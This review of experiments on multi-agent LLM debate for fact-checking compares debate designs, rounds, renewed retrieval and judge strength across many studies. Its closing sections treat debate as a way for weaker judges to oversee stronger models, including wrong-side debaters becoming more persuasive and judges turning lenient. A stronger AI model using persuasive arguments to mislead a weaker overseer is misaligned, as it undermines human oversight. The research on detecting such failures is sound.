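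Models can also overuse neutral verdicts when there is no debate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same packet of evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each packet mixed the annotators' evidence with passages about other claims. Forty-five claims were labelled "not enough evidence", but Qwen 3.5 9B gave that verdict on 93 and the larger Qwen 3.5 27B on 151. Overall, the larger model judged 156 claims correctly and the smaller one 186.

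One claim was that two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The annotators labelled the claim as supported, and so did the 9B model. The 27B model's verdict was that there was not enough evidence, because nothing connected those names to the event. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed its instructions more closely than the annotators followed theirs. Some of the apparent excess caution may come from a strict reading of the prompt.

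When the evidence is mixed, judges often make the opposite error and pick a side. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested models on 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting evidence". Four recent models picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of them, and a voting panel of three models did so on 18.7%. The prompt described the conflicting label in detail, gave three examples of it and forbade the models to reduce such cases to one side.

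One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. Xu later asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided. Two of them gave answers reliable enough to use, and these two identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. A debate would present both sides to the judge, but a judge that can already detect the conflict may need something else, such as training on when to use the label for conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC's annotators never reported how well they agreed on this label specifically, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

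### Debate against other ways to spend the computation

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work among roles beats asking one model several times. In their procedure, called a Tribunal, an advocate quotes passages that support or refute the claim, and a challenger separately quotes counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it was supposed to prove, and fixed rules turn the accepted quotations into a verdict. The roles don't reply to one another, so the Tribunal resembles an opening-only debate, although its advocate can argue for or against the claim.

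With Qwen 3.5 9B in every role, the Tribunal was right on 164 of the 300 claims. A single call to the same model was right on 186, and a majority vote over five calls was right on 196. The Tribunal got 32 fewer claims right than the vote, though both used between 17,000 and 19,000 tokens per claim.

The design explains part of the gap. The Tribunal reached no verdict on 132 claims, including 63 that the single call got right, and it almost never returned "conflicting evidence", the correct label for 45 claims. In one case, the claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's economy, while the sources put it at between 8% and 11%. The auditor accepted that this refuted the claim, but a rule about dates blocked the finding. The Tribunal's verdicts were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single model's verdicts other than "not enough evidence". When Pavlíček and colleagues used the single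 model's verdict wherever the Tribunal had none, the combination was right on 195 claims, one fewer than the vote.

In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) obtained better results with a more elaborate debate that classifies news texts as real or fake. Each side has four GPT-4o agents, which handle the opening statement, rebuttal, free debate and closing statement. In the fifth stage, one judge summarises the debate and five others score the two sides on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics. Each of these five judges divides seven points between the sides. The total is 35, an odd number, so the sides cannot tie and the verdict is never neutral.

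The table shows accuracy on Weibo21, a set of Chinese social-media posts, and on FakeNewsDataset, a set of English news texts. In the self-criticism condition, one model repeatedly reviews and revises its own answer. The plain debate has two advocates, one judge and four rounds.

| Method (all GPT-4o) | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Self-criticism | 76.3% | 73.7% |
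| Plain debate | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| Debate-to-Detect | 82.2% | 81.7% |

The plain debate scored about ten points higher than a single call on Weibo21 and more than eight points higher on FakeNewsDataset, but only about one point higher than self-criticism. Most of the gain over a single call therefore did not require an opponent. The full system improved further through several additions, of which the five-part scoring contributed most. Removing that scoring lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on Weibo21 and 4.9 on FakeNewsDataset. Removing the separate stages but keeping four rounds lowered it by 1.8 and 3.3 points, which suggests that giving each round a distinct job helps.

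The judge again mattered more than the advocates. When Han and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in one stage at a time, replacing it in the judging stage lowered F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, the most, by 6.9 points. The same was true in the Tribunal, where changing the model that proposed quotations altered the correctness of 8% to 10% of verdicts, about as much as shuffling the evidence and voting did for a single judge. Changing the auditor to a model of another size altered about twice as many.

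Debate-to-Detect does not search for documents, so its agents argue from the news text and GPT-4o's built-in knowledge. ED2D, a later system by some of the same researchers, adds outside evidence. In a sample Debate-to-Detect debate about whether strong liquor prevents COVID-19, the refuting side cited an original interview and figures from the World Health Organization. It won by 25 points to 10, and its conclusion is correct, but the judges had no documents to check either source against.

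### What happens when the number of rounds changes

Han and colleagues varied the debate from one to six rounds on texts from FakeNewsDataset. Four rounds worked best for texts of up to 100 words, five for texts of 100 to 300 words, and six for texts of 300 to 400 words. The pattern makes sense, since longer texts contain more statements to dispute. But each length group had only 50 texts, so each text changed accuracy by two percentage points, and the best of the six settings could easily have scored highest by chance.

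The two-round version had only an opening and a closing statement, and the first rebuttal appeared in the three-round version. Any improvement from two rounds to three could therefore come from the longer debate, from letting the sides answer each other, or both.

In an older experiment with consensus debate, the benefit ended sooner. In *Breaking Event Rumor Detection via Stance-Separated Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo assessed rumours about COVID-19 on Twitter and Weibo. One copy started with readers' comments that supported the rumour and the other with comments that opposed it. Each could revise its assessment after reading the other's. If they still disagreed at the end, a judge decided the verdict.

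Accuracy with the debate was 76.5% on Twitter and 81.0% on Weibo, compared with 64.5% and 73.7% for a single agent. The improvement came within the first two rounds, after which accuracy only fluctuated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most pairs had agreed by then, and that the judge gave unstable answers on the few remaining cases. The two copies started from different comments, so the first exchange could give each of them new information, and there was less left to share in later rounds.

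Ji (2026) measured how much new material a second round contains when all the agents start with the same documents (*More Debate, Same Evidence*). Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat act as a sceptic, a defender and a subject expert. They assess a claim separately in round one, then read one another's arguments and may change their verdicts in round two. A fixed rule combines the final votes, usually by majority. Because the agents can change sides, the format is closer to consensus debate than to a debate between advocates.

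Ji measured how far each second-round argument was in meaning from the first-round arguments, on a scale where zero means no difference. The median distance was 0.068, and only one argument in twenty exceeded 0.347. Most second-round arguments therefore added little. The measure could still miss a short but decisive correction, such as pointing out that a population figure is from 2008, not 2020, because changing one date barely alters a paragraph's overall meaning.

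The agents' confidence also carried over from one round to the next. Confidence in round two had a correlation of 0.69 with confidence in round one, but only 0.10 with whether the verdict was right. It became slightly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had higher confidence 53.5% of the time in round one and 60.6% in round two, compared with 50% by chance. Calibration remained poor. Verdicts with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, less often than verdicts with 60% to 70% confidence.

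Ji ran the panel on six test sets with 1,950 examples in total. Compared with a single call to GPT-5 mini, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher on VitaminC, a set built from small edits to Wikipedia, to 4.4 points lower on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The panel did reliably better on two sets and reliably worse on one, and the results on the other three were inconclusive. The panel and the single call used different models, so these differences do not measure the effect of debating. When Ji compared the panel with a single call to a reasoning model instead, the panel was 1.3 points less accurate on VitaminC.

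A comparison within the panel comes closer to isolating the effect of the exchange. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when agents could see the record of the first round and 78.8% when they couldn't. Reading earlier arguments seems to have helped on this set, even though the replies contained little that was new. But the single call to GPT-5 mini scored 82.8% on WiCE, so much of this benefit may have made up for problems the panel itself had created.

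On every test set, the defender and the expert also tended to be wrong on the same examples, with error correlations between 0.67 and 0.93, and together they could outvote the sceptic. In a separate test on 120 examples, Ji rewrote the agents' instructions in seven ways, and 49 examples stayed wrong under the original and every rewrite. Another round among the same three agents would probably have left most of those errors in place, because the agents used the same documents and misread them in the same way.

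### When each side has different documents

The evidence can stay fixed even when each advocate sees only part of it. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chen, Tsai and Peng, 2025) describes a system that divides the documents between the advocates. The system finds ten articles about a health claim, and GPT-4o decides whether each article supports or refutes the claim. Articles count for more if they have features of a scientific paper, such as a description of the experiment and its limitations. If the weighted articles favor one side clearly enough, the system gives a verdict without a debate.

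Otherwise, the supporting advocate receives passages from the supporting articles, and the refuting advocate receives passages from the refuting ones. The judge reads only what the advocates write. After each round that follows the opening statements, the judge answers "support", "refute" or "continue", and after five rounds it must choose a side. In theory, debate is more likely to help here than in DebateCV, because each advocate has information that the other advocate and the judge lack.

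The results are F1 scores, averaged over the two labels. Adding the debate stage raised the score from 74.3 to 82.4 on HealthFC, a set of everyday health claims, and from 78.3 to 81.4 on TREC-Health, a set of consumer health questions. On SciFact, the score fell from 85.5 to 83.1, but only about 66 of the 188 claims went to a debate, so a few verdicts could account for the fall. Chen and colleagues report the best of three runs for each method, which makes small differences harder to trust.

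The gain on HealthFC is large, but the debate was compared with a weak alternative. Without the debate, the system relies on its weighted count of articles, even when they are almost evenly split. A single model call given both sets of passages might have done as well as the debate, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test a debate that ended with the opening statements, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from the judge's option to continue.

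### More thorough justifications

Even if later rounds rarely change a verdict, they might help the judge explain it. In the rating study by He and colleagues, DebateCV's justifications averaged 3.67 for the evidence they used, against 2.60 for HerO's. Both systems had labelled all 50 claims correctly, so the ratings don't cover wrong verdicts. A thorough justification for a wrong verdict could do more harm than a thin one.

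The study also did not include a one-round version of DebateCV, so the ratings cannot establish whether later rounds improved the justifications. With the trained Llama judge and retrieved evidence, 71% of DebateCV's correct verdicts came from debates that ended in round one. If the 50 claims were typical, most of the justifications the raters preferred came from one-round debates.

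## Benchmark tests in which each round can bring new evidence

Searching again can bring independent sources into later rounds, which is one case where those rounds should, in theory, help. Systems that search during the debate do tend to beat simpler debates. But they also read many more documents, and a single model could search again without a debate.

### Searching again after reading another agent's answer

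Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, give two copies of the same model different search tools. One agent searches an index of Wikipedia articles, the other searches the live web, and every search returns three documents. Neither agent has a side to defend, and both are told that the goal is to agree on an accurate answer, so this is a consensus debate.

In round one, each agent writes a search query from the claim alone, reads the results, explains its reasoning and answers "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". In later rounds, each agent sees the other's last answer and its own last query. It keeps or rewrites the query, searches again, and answers based on the new documents and the other agent's argument. It never sees the other agent's documents.

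A claim about the baseball player Mel Ott's runs batted in shows how a rewritten query can help. The early queries returned figures only for individual seasons, and the system answered "not enough info". A later query for his career total returned 1,860, which led the system to the right verdict.

The debate ends when both agents give the same verdict and each scores above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for answer relevance. Faithfulness is the share of statements in an agent's answer that follow from its documents. To score relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer could be answering, and a program measures how close they are in meaning to the original question. If the agents still haven't met the conditions for ending the debate after round three, a judge reads the whole exchange and each agent's average scores, then picks the verdict.

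The scores measure whether an answer fits its documents, which may be out of date. An answer that cited the 36% figure for Nigeria's urban population could pass both tests, even though that figure is for 2008.

### What Tool-MAD gained, and from what

Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 200 claims from each of four datasets. FEVEROUS extends FEVER to claims that need Wikipedia tables as well as text, and FAVIQ derives its claims from questions people asked when looking for information. All methods in the table use GPT-4o mini. The debate with one search is MADKE, an earlier system that gathers its documents before the debate starts.

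| Method | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no documents | 62.0% | 37.0% | 56.0% | 33.0% |
| Debate with one search | 72.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 73.0% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

The debate with one search already achieved most of the improvement over the model alone. Tool-MAD added another 1.0 to 5.5 points, or two to eleven claims per set. With Llama-3.3-70B, its lead over MADKE was much larger, up to 35.5 points on AVeriTeC. But MADKE scored only 31.0% there, compared with 51.0% for Llama without documents, so the lead probably reflects a poor baseline more than a benefit from renewed retrieval.

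Tool-MAD's 62.0% on AVeriTeC is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering "refuted" would have scored about as well unless the sample was unusual. And the comparison lacks a strong single model with documents. The only single agent that could search scored 24.0% on AVeriTeC, worse than the same model without documents.

Jeong and colleagues varied the number of rounds only on FEVER. Accuracy was lowest when the debate stopped after round one, rose until round three and dipped slightly at round four. Another experiment, which helps explain the rise, had the agents debate as usual but search with the original claim every time. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS and 1.0 on AVeriTeC, and did not change on FAVIQ. Rewriting the query therefore added at most five correct verdicts per 200 claims.

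The choice of tools mattered more. Accuracy was 5.5 to 11 points higher when one agent used Wikipedia and the other used the web than when both used the same tool. That advantage exists from the first search. A second round lets each agent learn something about the other's documents, much as in the health system by Chen and colleagues, where each advocate holds different articles. A single model that read the results from both tools would not need the exchange, but Jeong and colleagues did not test one.

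Live search can find evidence that is newer than a claim's label. For a claim about the Fort Myers police department, the web agent found that the police chief had recently died, which pointed to "refuted", but the test set's label dated from before the death and was still "supported". A live search could also find the fact-check from which AVeriTeC took a claim and its label, and Jeong and colleagues mention no filter to prevent this.

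### A fact-check run as a court case

PROClaim keeps the two sides fixed during a debate, so it is a better test of advocates that can search for new evidence as they argue. Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*, tested it on 120 true or false claims from Check-COVID. GPT-5-mini argues for each claim and DeepSeek-V3.2 argues against it. The system searches abstracts of medical papers about COVID-19 published from 2020 to 2024.

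One example was the false claim that damage to heart muscle cells is not associated with COVID-19 in hospital patients. Before the debate, a model split this claim into seven premises. The system searched for each premise and ran one extra search for each side, and each advocate saw what the other had found. A model then scored every document from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and multiplied the two scores. The system admits documents that score above 0.5 (21 for this claim), marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed and discards the rest.

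Each round begins with a new search. Each advocate names one gap in the evidence, and a model turns this into a query using the last four messages and the advocate's latest self-critique. A presiding model called the Court then makes the query more precise. In the heart case, the refuting advocate asked for the patient-level data behind the studies its opponent had cited. The Court turned this into a search for studies of hospital patients in which tissue samples had confirmed the damage. Each side's search can return up to three documents, and a filter rejects any that are too similar to the evidence already in the debate.

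The advocates then argue. The supporting advocate said that markers of heart damage also rise in other severe illnesses, and the refuting advocate cited autopsies that had found dead heart muscle cells. Either side may ask for an expert witness, played by another model. The supporting advocate asked for a cardiologist, who said the evidence did not support that advocate's claim. Afterwards, each advocate scores itself for logic, novelty and rebuttal and names the evidence it still lacks, which informs the next search. A separate critic also scores both sides.

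In round two, the refuting advocate raised the autopsies and the markers again. The supporting advocate made one relevant reply, that autopsy findings varied from patient to patient, and otherwise restated its case.

When the debate ends, the advocates switch sides and debate again, starting from the documents admitted at the outset. Three judges, each a different model, read the record of both debates and vote. They correctly rejected the heart claim by two votes to one. By then the system had made 40 searches, collected 124 documents and used 441,109 tokens.

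### Running out of new evidence

To measure how new a document is, PROClaim represents each text as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. It then finds the most similar document already in the debate and subtracts the similarity between the two from 1, so an exact copy scores 0. The filter rejects any document that scores below 0.20.

Novelty falls as the debate goes on and approaches this cut-off from about round four, which Chowdhury and colleagues take as support for stopping early. The later averages rest on few cases, since the number of data points drops from 2,031 in round one to 208 in round four and 26 in round six. Some of the decline also occurs because every admitted document is one more possible match for the next, so scores tend to fall even if the searches stay equally good. The collection of abstracts is also fixed, and a search of the open web might keep finding new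 evidence for longer.

A document that adds little new wording can still be valuable. Two abstracts about the same drug can use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions. A filter based on similarity might reject the second abstract, even though it could be the most important document in the debate for checking the claim.

PROClaim allows up to ten rounds but has four rules for stopping sooner. The table shows which rule ended each of 360 debates, from three runs on the 120 claims.

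| Reason for stopping | Debates |
|---|---|
| The advocates' self-scores had levelled off | 179 (49.7%) |
| The Court had heard enough | 147 (40.8%) |
| The critic considered the key premises settled | 23 (6.4%) |
| Searches had stopped finding new evidence | 11 (3.1%) |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the advocates usually run out of arguments before they exhaust the evidence in the collection. But the rule for stopping when searches find little new evidence had little chance to apply, because it requires average novelty below 0.10 in two successive searches and a typical claim went through only about five and a half rounds across both debates. Nine in ten debates ended because a model rated its own performance as having levelled off or because the Court declared itself ready to decide. In either case, another search might still have found new evidence.

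### How much credit renewed retrieval deserves

Chowdhury and colleagues removed one part of PROClaim at a time and ran each version on the same 120 claims. If a version held two debates, the number of rounds is the total for both. The plain debate has two advocates, one judge and none of PROClaim's additions.

| Version | Accuracy | Rounds | Documents | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.7% | 5.47 | 67.5 | 210,900 |
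| No self-critique | 80.8% | 7.06 | 81.5 | 247,300 |
| One judge instead of three | 78.3% | 5.29 | 68.8 | 195,900 |
| No role switching | 77.5% | 2.88 | 54.0 | 147,300 |
| No renewed retrieval | 74.2% | 6.00 | 37.5 | 188,900 |
| Plain debate | 71.7% | 2.00 | 12.1 | 18,900 |

Removing renewed retrieval caused the largest drop, 7.5 points. This version also had a cap of three rounds per debate instead of ten and could not stop early, so every claim went through exactly six rounds. The full system averaged 5.47 rounds, so the total length was similar and the comparison is more useful than the lower cap suggests.

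But the gap is only nine claims, and PROClaim's results vary a lot between runs. Its three full runs scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, a spread of about 19 claims. The 81.7% in the table comes from a majority vote over those runs, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues report no repeat runs for the reduced versions. They attribute the weakest run to how a model split the claims into premises, which biased the later searches. The later rounds did not correct this bias, and the judges in that run agreed with one another about as much as usual.

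Other rows suggest that longer debates and more documents do not by themselves improve the verdict. Without self-critique, the debates were longer and collected 14 more documents per claim, but the system got one fewer claim right. Without the second debate, it got five fewer right, but that debate also brought in new documents, so its arguments may not explain the difference.

The most serious challenge to PROClaim comes from the same paper, in which a single call to GPT-5-mini, given about 19 documents, was right on 85.8% of the claims. That was five more claims than the full system got right. A single call to DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 80.0%. These two models serve as PROClaim's advocates, so the full system did about as well as its advocates did when each answered alone. The system scored ten points higher than the plain debate, but the plain debate was a weak baseline.

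PROClaim's scoring also counts a claim as supported if the judges' verdict is "inconclusive", by analogy with a defendant who is innocent until proven guilty. The test contains no claims with a neutral label, and one of the judges often answered "inconclusive" on true claims, so the rule can turn an undecided verdict into a correct one. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Outside the test, the rule would label a rumour as supported whenever the judges could not tell whether it was true.

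In reply to the GPT-5-mini result, Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a single call lacks "Deliberative Traceability and Adversarial Robustness". PROClaim records which documents it admitted, what each side argued and how each judge voted. This record is useful to an editor who wants to review a verdict, although it can be very long.

The argument about robustness is weaker. Chowdhury and colleagues show that GPT-5-mini could argue convincingly for either side of the heart claim when told to. An advocate is supposed to do this, so it doesn't show that the model's own verdict would change as easily. They also found that the advocates' self-scores fluctuated more in debates that led to wrong verdicts, which could serve as a warning. But the evidence is a set of plots with at most ten debates each, and they did not measure how many errors the warning would catch. Checking whether a single model's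 repeated answers disagree might give a similar warning with less computation.

### More evidence and better calibration

PROClaim's stated confidence depends mainly on how many judges agree, with adjustments for the advocates' self-critique and their consistency after switching sides. Chowdhury and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.034, meaning confidence and accuracy differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. They calculated this error from 118 verdicts, of which 95.8% were right. That accuracy is close to that of the best of the three runs and far above the overall 81.7%.

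The average confidence for those verdicts was about 94%. If the system was equally confident in its other two runs, in which it was right about 80% of the time, it was overconfident in them by about 14 points. The published figure therefore doesn't show that the debate produces well-calibrated verdicts.

In the version without renewed retrieval, agreement among the judges rose from 0.468 to 0.599 on a scale that corrects for chance, while accuracy fell. Because confidence depends mainly on agreement, this version would probably have been more confident while making more mistakes. Theory also predicts this problem when rounds repeat old evidence. New documents may improve calibration partly by giving judges reasons to disagree.

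### Another round only when the opponent finds a serious flaw

A system can continue the debate only when the opponent finds something wrong, instead of measuring novelty or having a judge decide when to stop. *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank, with GPT-4o in every role.

The system splits a question into as many as eight claims and looks for text, tables and charts about each. If a claim has enough evidence of the right kind, it skips the debate. Otherwise an affirmative counsel drafts a statement, and an adversarial counsel checks it for flaws such as the wrong financial year or a cause that the evidence does not establish. Only a flaw of high severity leads to another round, and the limit is two. The system does not search for more evidence between rounds.

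About 65% of cases went to debate. When Faria and colleagues removed the debate, the system answered 52.4% of 500 questions completely correctly, down from 59.2%. Faithfulness, which here measures how well the evidence supports the answers, fell from 0.889 to 0.770. Each of the system's two checks on grounding had a smaller effect.

The debate looks less valuable when CLAIR-Fin is compared with simpler systems. A system that searched once and then answered had a faithfulness of 0.780, slightly higher than CLAIR-Fin without its debate. The debate may therefore have compensated for weaknesses in the rest of the design. Another single-pass system searched with a hypothetical answer, a technique that HerO also uses, and reached 0.874. A better first search achieved most of the same improvement without a debate.

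It is also unclear how the debate could have had such a large effect, because the judge that writes the final answer receives the evidence but not the two counsels' arguments. This is meant to prevent a flawed debate from misleading the judge, but it should also prevent a good debate from helping much.

Faria and colleagues acknowledge that they compared adaptive debate only with no debate, not with a fixed two rounds for every disputed claim. The result therefore doesn't show that stopping according to the severity of flaws works better than always running two rounds. They also point out that a causal claim can skip debate if a single passage supports it. This makes the adversarial counsel least likely to review overstated causation, one of the flaws it is meant to catch.

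The flaws that the opponent found did not predict errors well either. CLAIR-Fin combines them with other warning signs into a risk score, whose correlation with correctness was only −0.072. Answers with higher risk scores did tend to be correct slightly less often, but the relationship is so weak that the score would hardly help an editor decide which answers to check.

*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025) instead has agents debate whether another search is worthwhile. One agent argues that the documents found so far are sufficient. A challenger argues that they are not and proposes a better query, and a judge picks the winner.

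### Searching again without arguing again

Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Chowdhury and colleagues tested a single model that was given all the documents a debate had collected. If that model had done as well as the debate, the arguing would have been useful only for finding documents, which other methods might do with less computation. Fact-checking systems that search repeatedly without advocates give some idea of how such a test would turn out.

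*Verify as You Go* (2026) tests a GPT-4 fact-checker with no opposing sides. When allowed one to six rounds of searching, it did best with three on both test sets, as did Tool-MAD on FEVER. Later searches helped less than the first. A plateau after three rounds can therefore appear without debate.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes a model that can request one more search before it answers. This raised accuracy from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 AVeriTeC claims, but lowered it from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 ClimateCheck claims. These changes amount to six more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck. The extra search returned eight passages and the original only three, so the gain may have come from reading more. With evidence chosen by the annotators, the same model scored 87.3% on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on ClimateCheck, so better evidence could have helped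 much more than the second search did.

Pavlíček and colleagues made a more direct comparison of searching and arguing with an early version of their Tribunal that could look for further evidence. With Qwen 3.5 9B on 100 AVeriTeC claims, a single judge was right on 50. Adding one further search and a second verdict left the score at 50, and no verdict changed between right and wrong. A vote over eight verdicts was right on 48 claims, and the Tribunal was right on 47. On 100 new claims, the judge was right on 39 and the Tribunal on 36, although the Tribunal made about 13 times as many model calls.

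Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66 and 60 on these two samples, so the model used its evidence badly from the start. Pavlíček and colleagues treat the results as measurements made during development. A stronger model might benefit more from either method.

Their other experiments show why another search can fail to help. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the verdict, again with the 9B model. In one condition, where the collections were so small that almost any search would find the right passages, repeated searching used two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain. With a single search, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence could settle. For 33 of these, the judge already had all the evidence it needed. In 15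 of those cases the judge itself gave that answer, and in the other 18 the program's safety rules substituted it for the judge's definite verdict.

In the other condition, the system had to search all of Wikipedia or the complete archive of web pages for a claim. Accuracy with one search fell by 17 to 29 points, leaving much more for later searches to recover. None of the methods that searched repeatedly made up the loss, including an agent that chose its own searches. That agent also showed no clear advantage on 714 further Wikipedia claims. One difficulty is that the judge can read only eight passages, so a new passage may displace a necessary one.

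The case for renewed retrieval is narrower than PROClaim's 7.5 points suggest. Another search can help when it reaches a different kind of source, as Tool-MAD's second tool does, or looks for a specific missing fact, such as Mel Ott's career total. There is less evidence that arguing again helps by itself. If it did in PROClaim, the system should have outperformed a single model with good documents, but GPT-5-mini alone did better with fewer than a third as many documents.

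## Experiments that add or remove rounds

When a system searches again before each new round of debate, extra rounds change both the evidence and the amount of argument. To measure the effect of argument alone, researchers have to keep the models, questions and evidence the same and change only the length of the debate. The experiments that come closest to this use stories, programming problems and mathematics instead of news claims, because the researchers need answers they can be sure of.

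### A story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, while the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most plausible wrong one. They wrote simultaneously in each round, so neither could reply to the other until round two. A program compared their quotations with the story and marked the exact matches, and the judge was told to trust only those.

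In theory, later rounds have a good chance of helping here, because the judge can't read the evidence and each round can bring new quotations. After three rounds of debate, the model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and answers. With consultancy, in which a single advocate argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, the judge was right 54% of the time. A judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, which left about 17 points of possible improvement for longer debates.

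Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as the debates got longer, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after round two. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their other experiments because that is the shortest debate in which a debater can criticise its opponent and then defend itself against criticism.

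They suggest that weaker judges cannot deliberate well over a long exchange, and that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to model judges as the rounds go on. They also attribute part of the decline to the debater with the right answer, which often failed to quote the passage that would have settled the question or repeated a quotation from an earlier round. Better quotations might therefore prevent the decline.

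One of their measurements doesn't fit this explanation well. In each round, every debater wrote 16 drafts, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. As the debate went on, that model rated the wrong side's drafts lower and the right side's drafts higher. If the individual arguments for the wrong answer were getting weaker, the problem may have been how the judge handled the whole transcript.

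### Debates with and without rebuttals

GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, and a current judge might follow a long debate more easily. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of newer models, with the stronger model in each pair as the debater and the weaker one as the judge.

One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. Both then make two speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the opening-only debate, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's first statement. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Khan and colleagues' consultants sometimes had to argue for an answer they would reject, but the proposer never does because it chose the solution itself.

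Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems with hidden tests. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output for a new grid. The table shows the share of verdicts that were wrong and how often the two kinds of debate led to the same verdict.

| Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate | Same verdict in both debates |
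|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 96.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 86.6% |

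Elasky and colleagues mainly report macro-F1, which averages separate scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. On this measure, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. For the last two pairs, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points. The experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about three to five points for these pairs, but not one as large as in the other three.

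The rebuttals contributed almost none of this. They changed one verdict out of 120 for the Gemini pair, seven out of 119 for the Opus pair, and 36 out of 976 for the larger Qwen pair, whose error rate rose slightly. Each problem went through both kinds of debate, so the comparison avoids the difficulty with DebateCV's accuracy by round, where the hardest claims stayed in the debate longest. The rebuttals also roughly doubled the number of tokens and raised the cost per problem from about 2 cents to 6 for the larger Qwen pair and from 76 cents to $1.55 for the Opus pair.

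The rebuttals did affect Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge. They changed 132 of its verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the solution to approving it. Its wrong approvals rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all verdicts, and its wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. The total error rate stayed almost the same, so accuracy alone would not show that the judge had become more lenient.

### How much the gain depends on a weak judge

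The larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points when Elasky and colleagues showed the same debates to Qwen3.5-122B, a judge as strong as the debaters. When they also used a simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The gain shrank because the stronger judge made fewer mistakes without a critic, not because the debates had become less useful to read.

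In this extra test, Elasky and colleagues also compared the two debate lengths four times, using each of the two prompts with each of the two judges. Opening-only debate scored between 84.6 and 84.7, and full debate between 83.3 and 84.7. Rebuttals did not raise the score in any of the four comparisons. A fact-checking system that uses one strong model in every role is closer to the setting with the stronger judge, so the critic would probably help it only a little, and further rounds even less.

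More text from the proposer's side did not make up for the lack of a critic either. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own solution. Compared with using one consultant, this made no clear difference with the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the Qwen3-4B judge.

### Whether the judge checks the objection

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge independently checks the critic's objection.

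The first condition clearly held for the three successful pairs. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge working alone, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairs, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for success.

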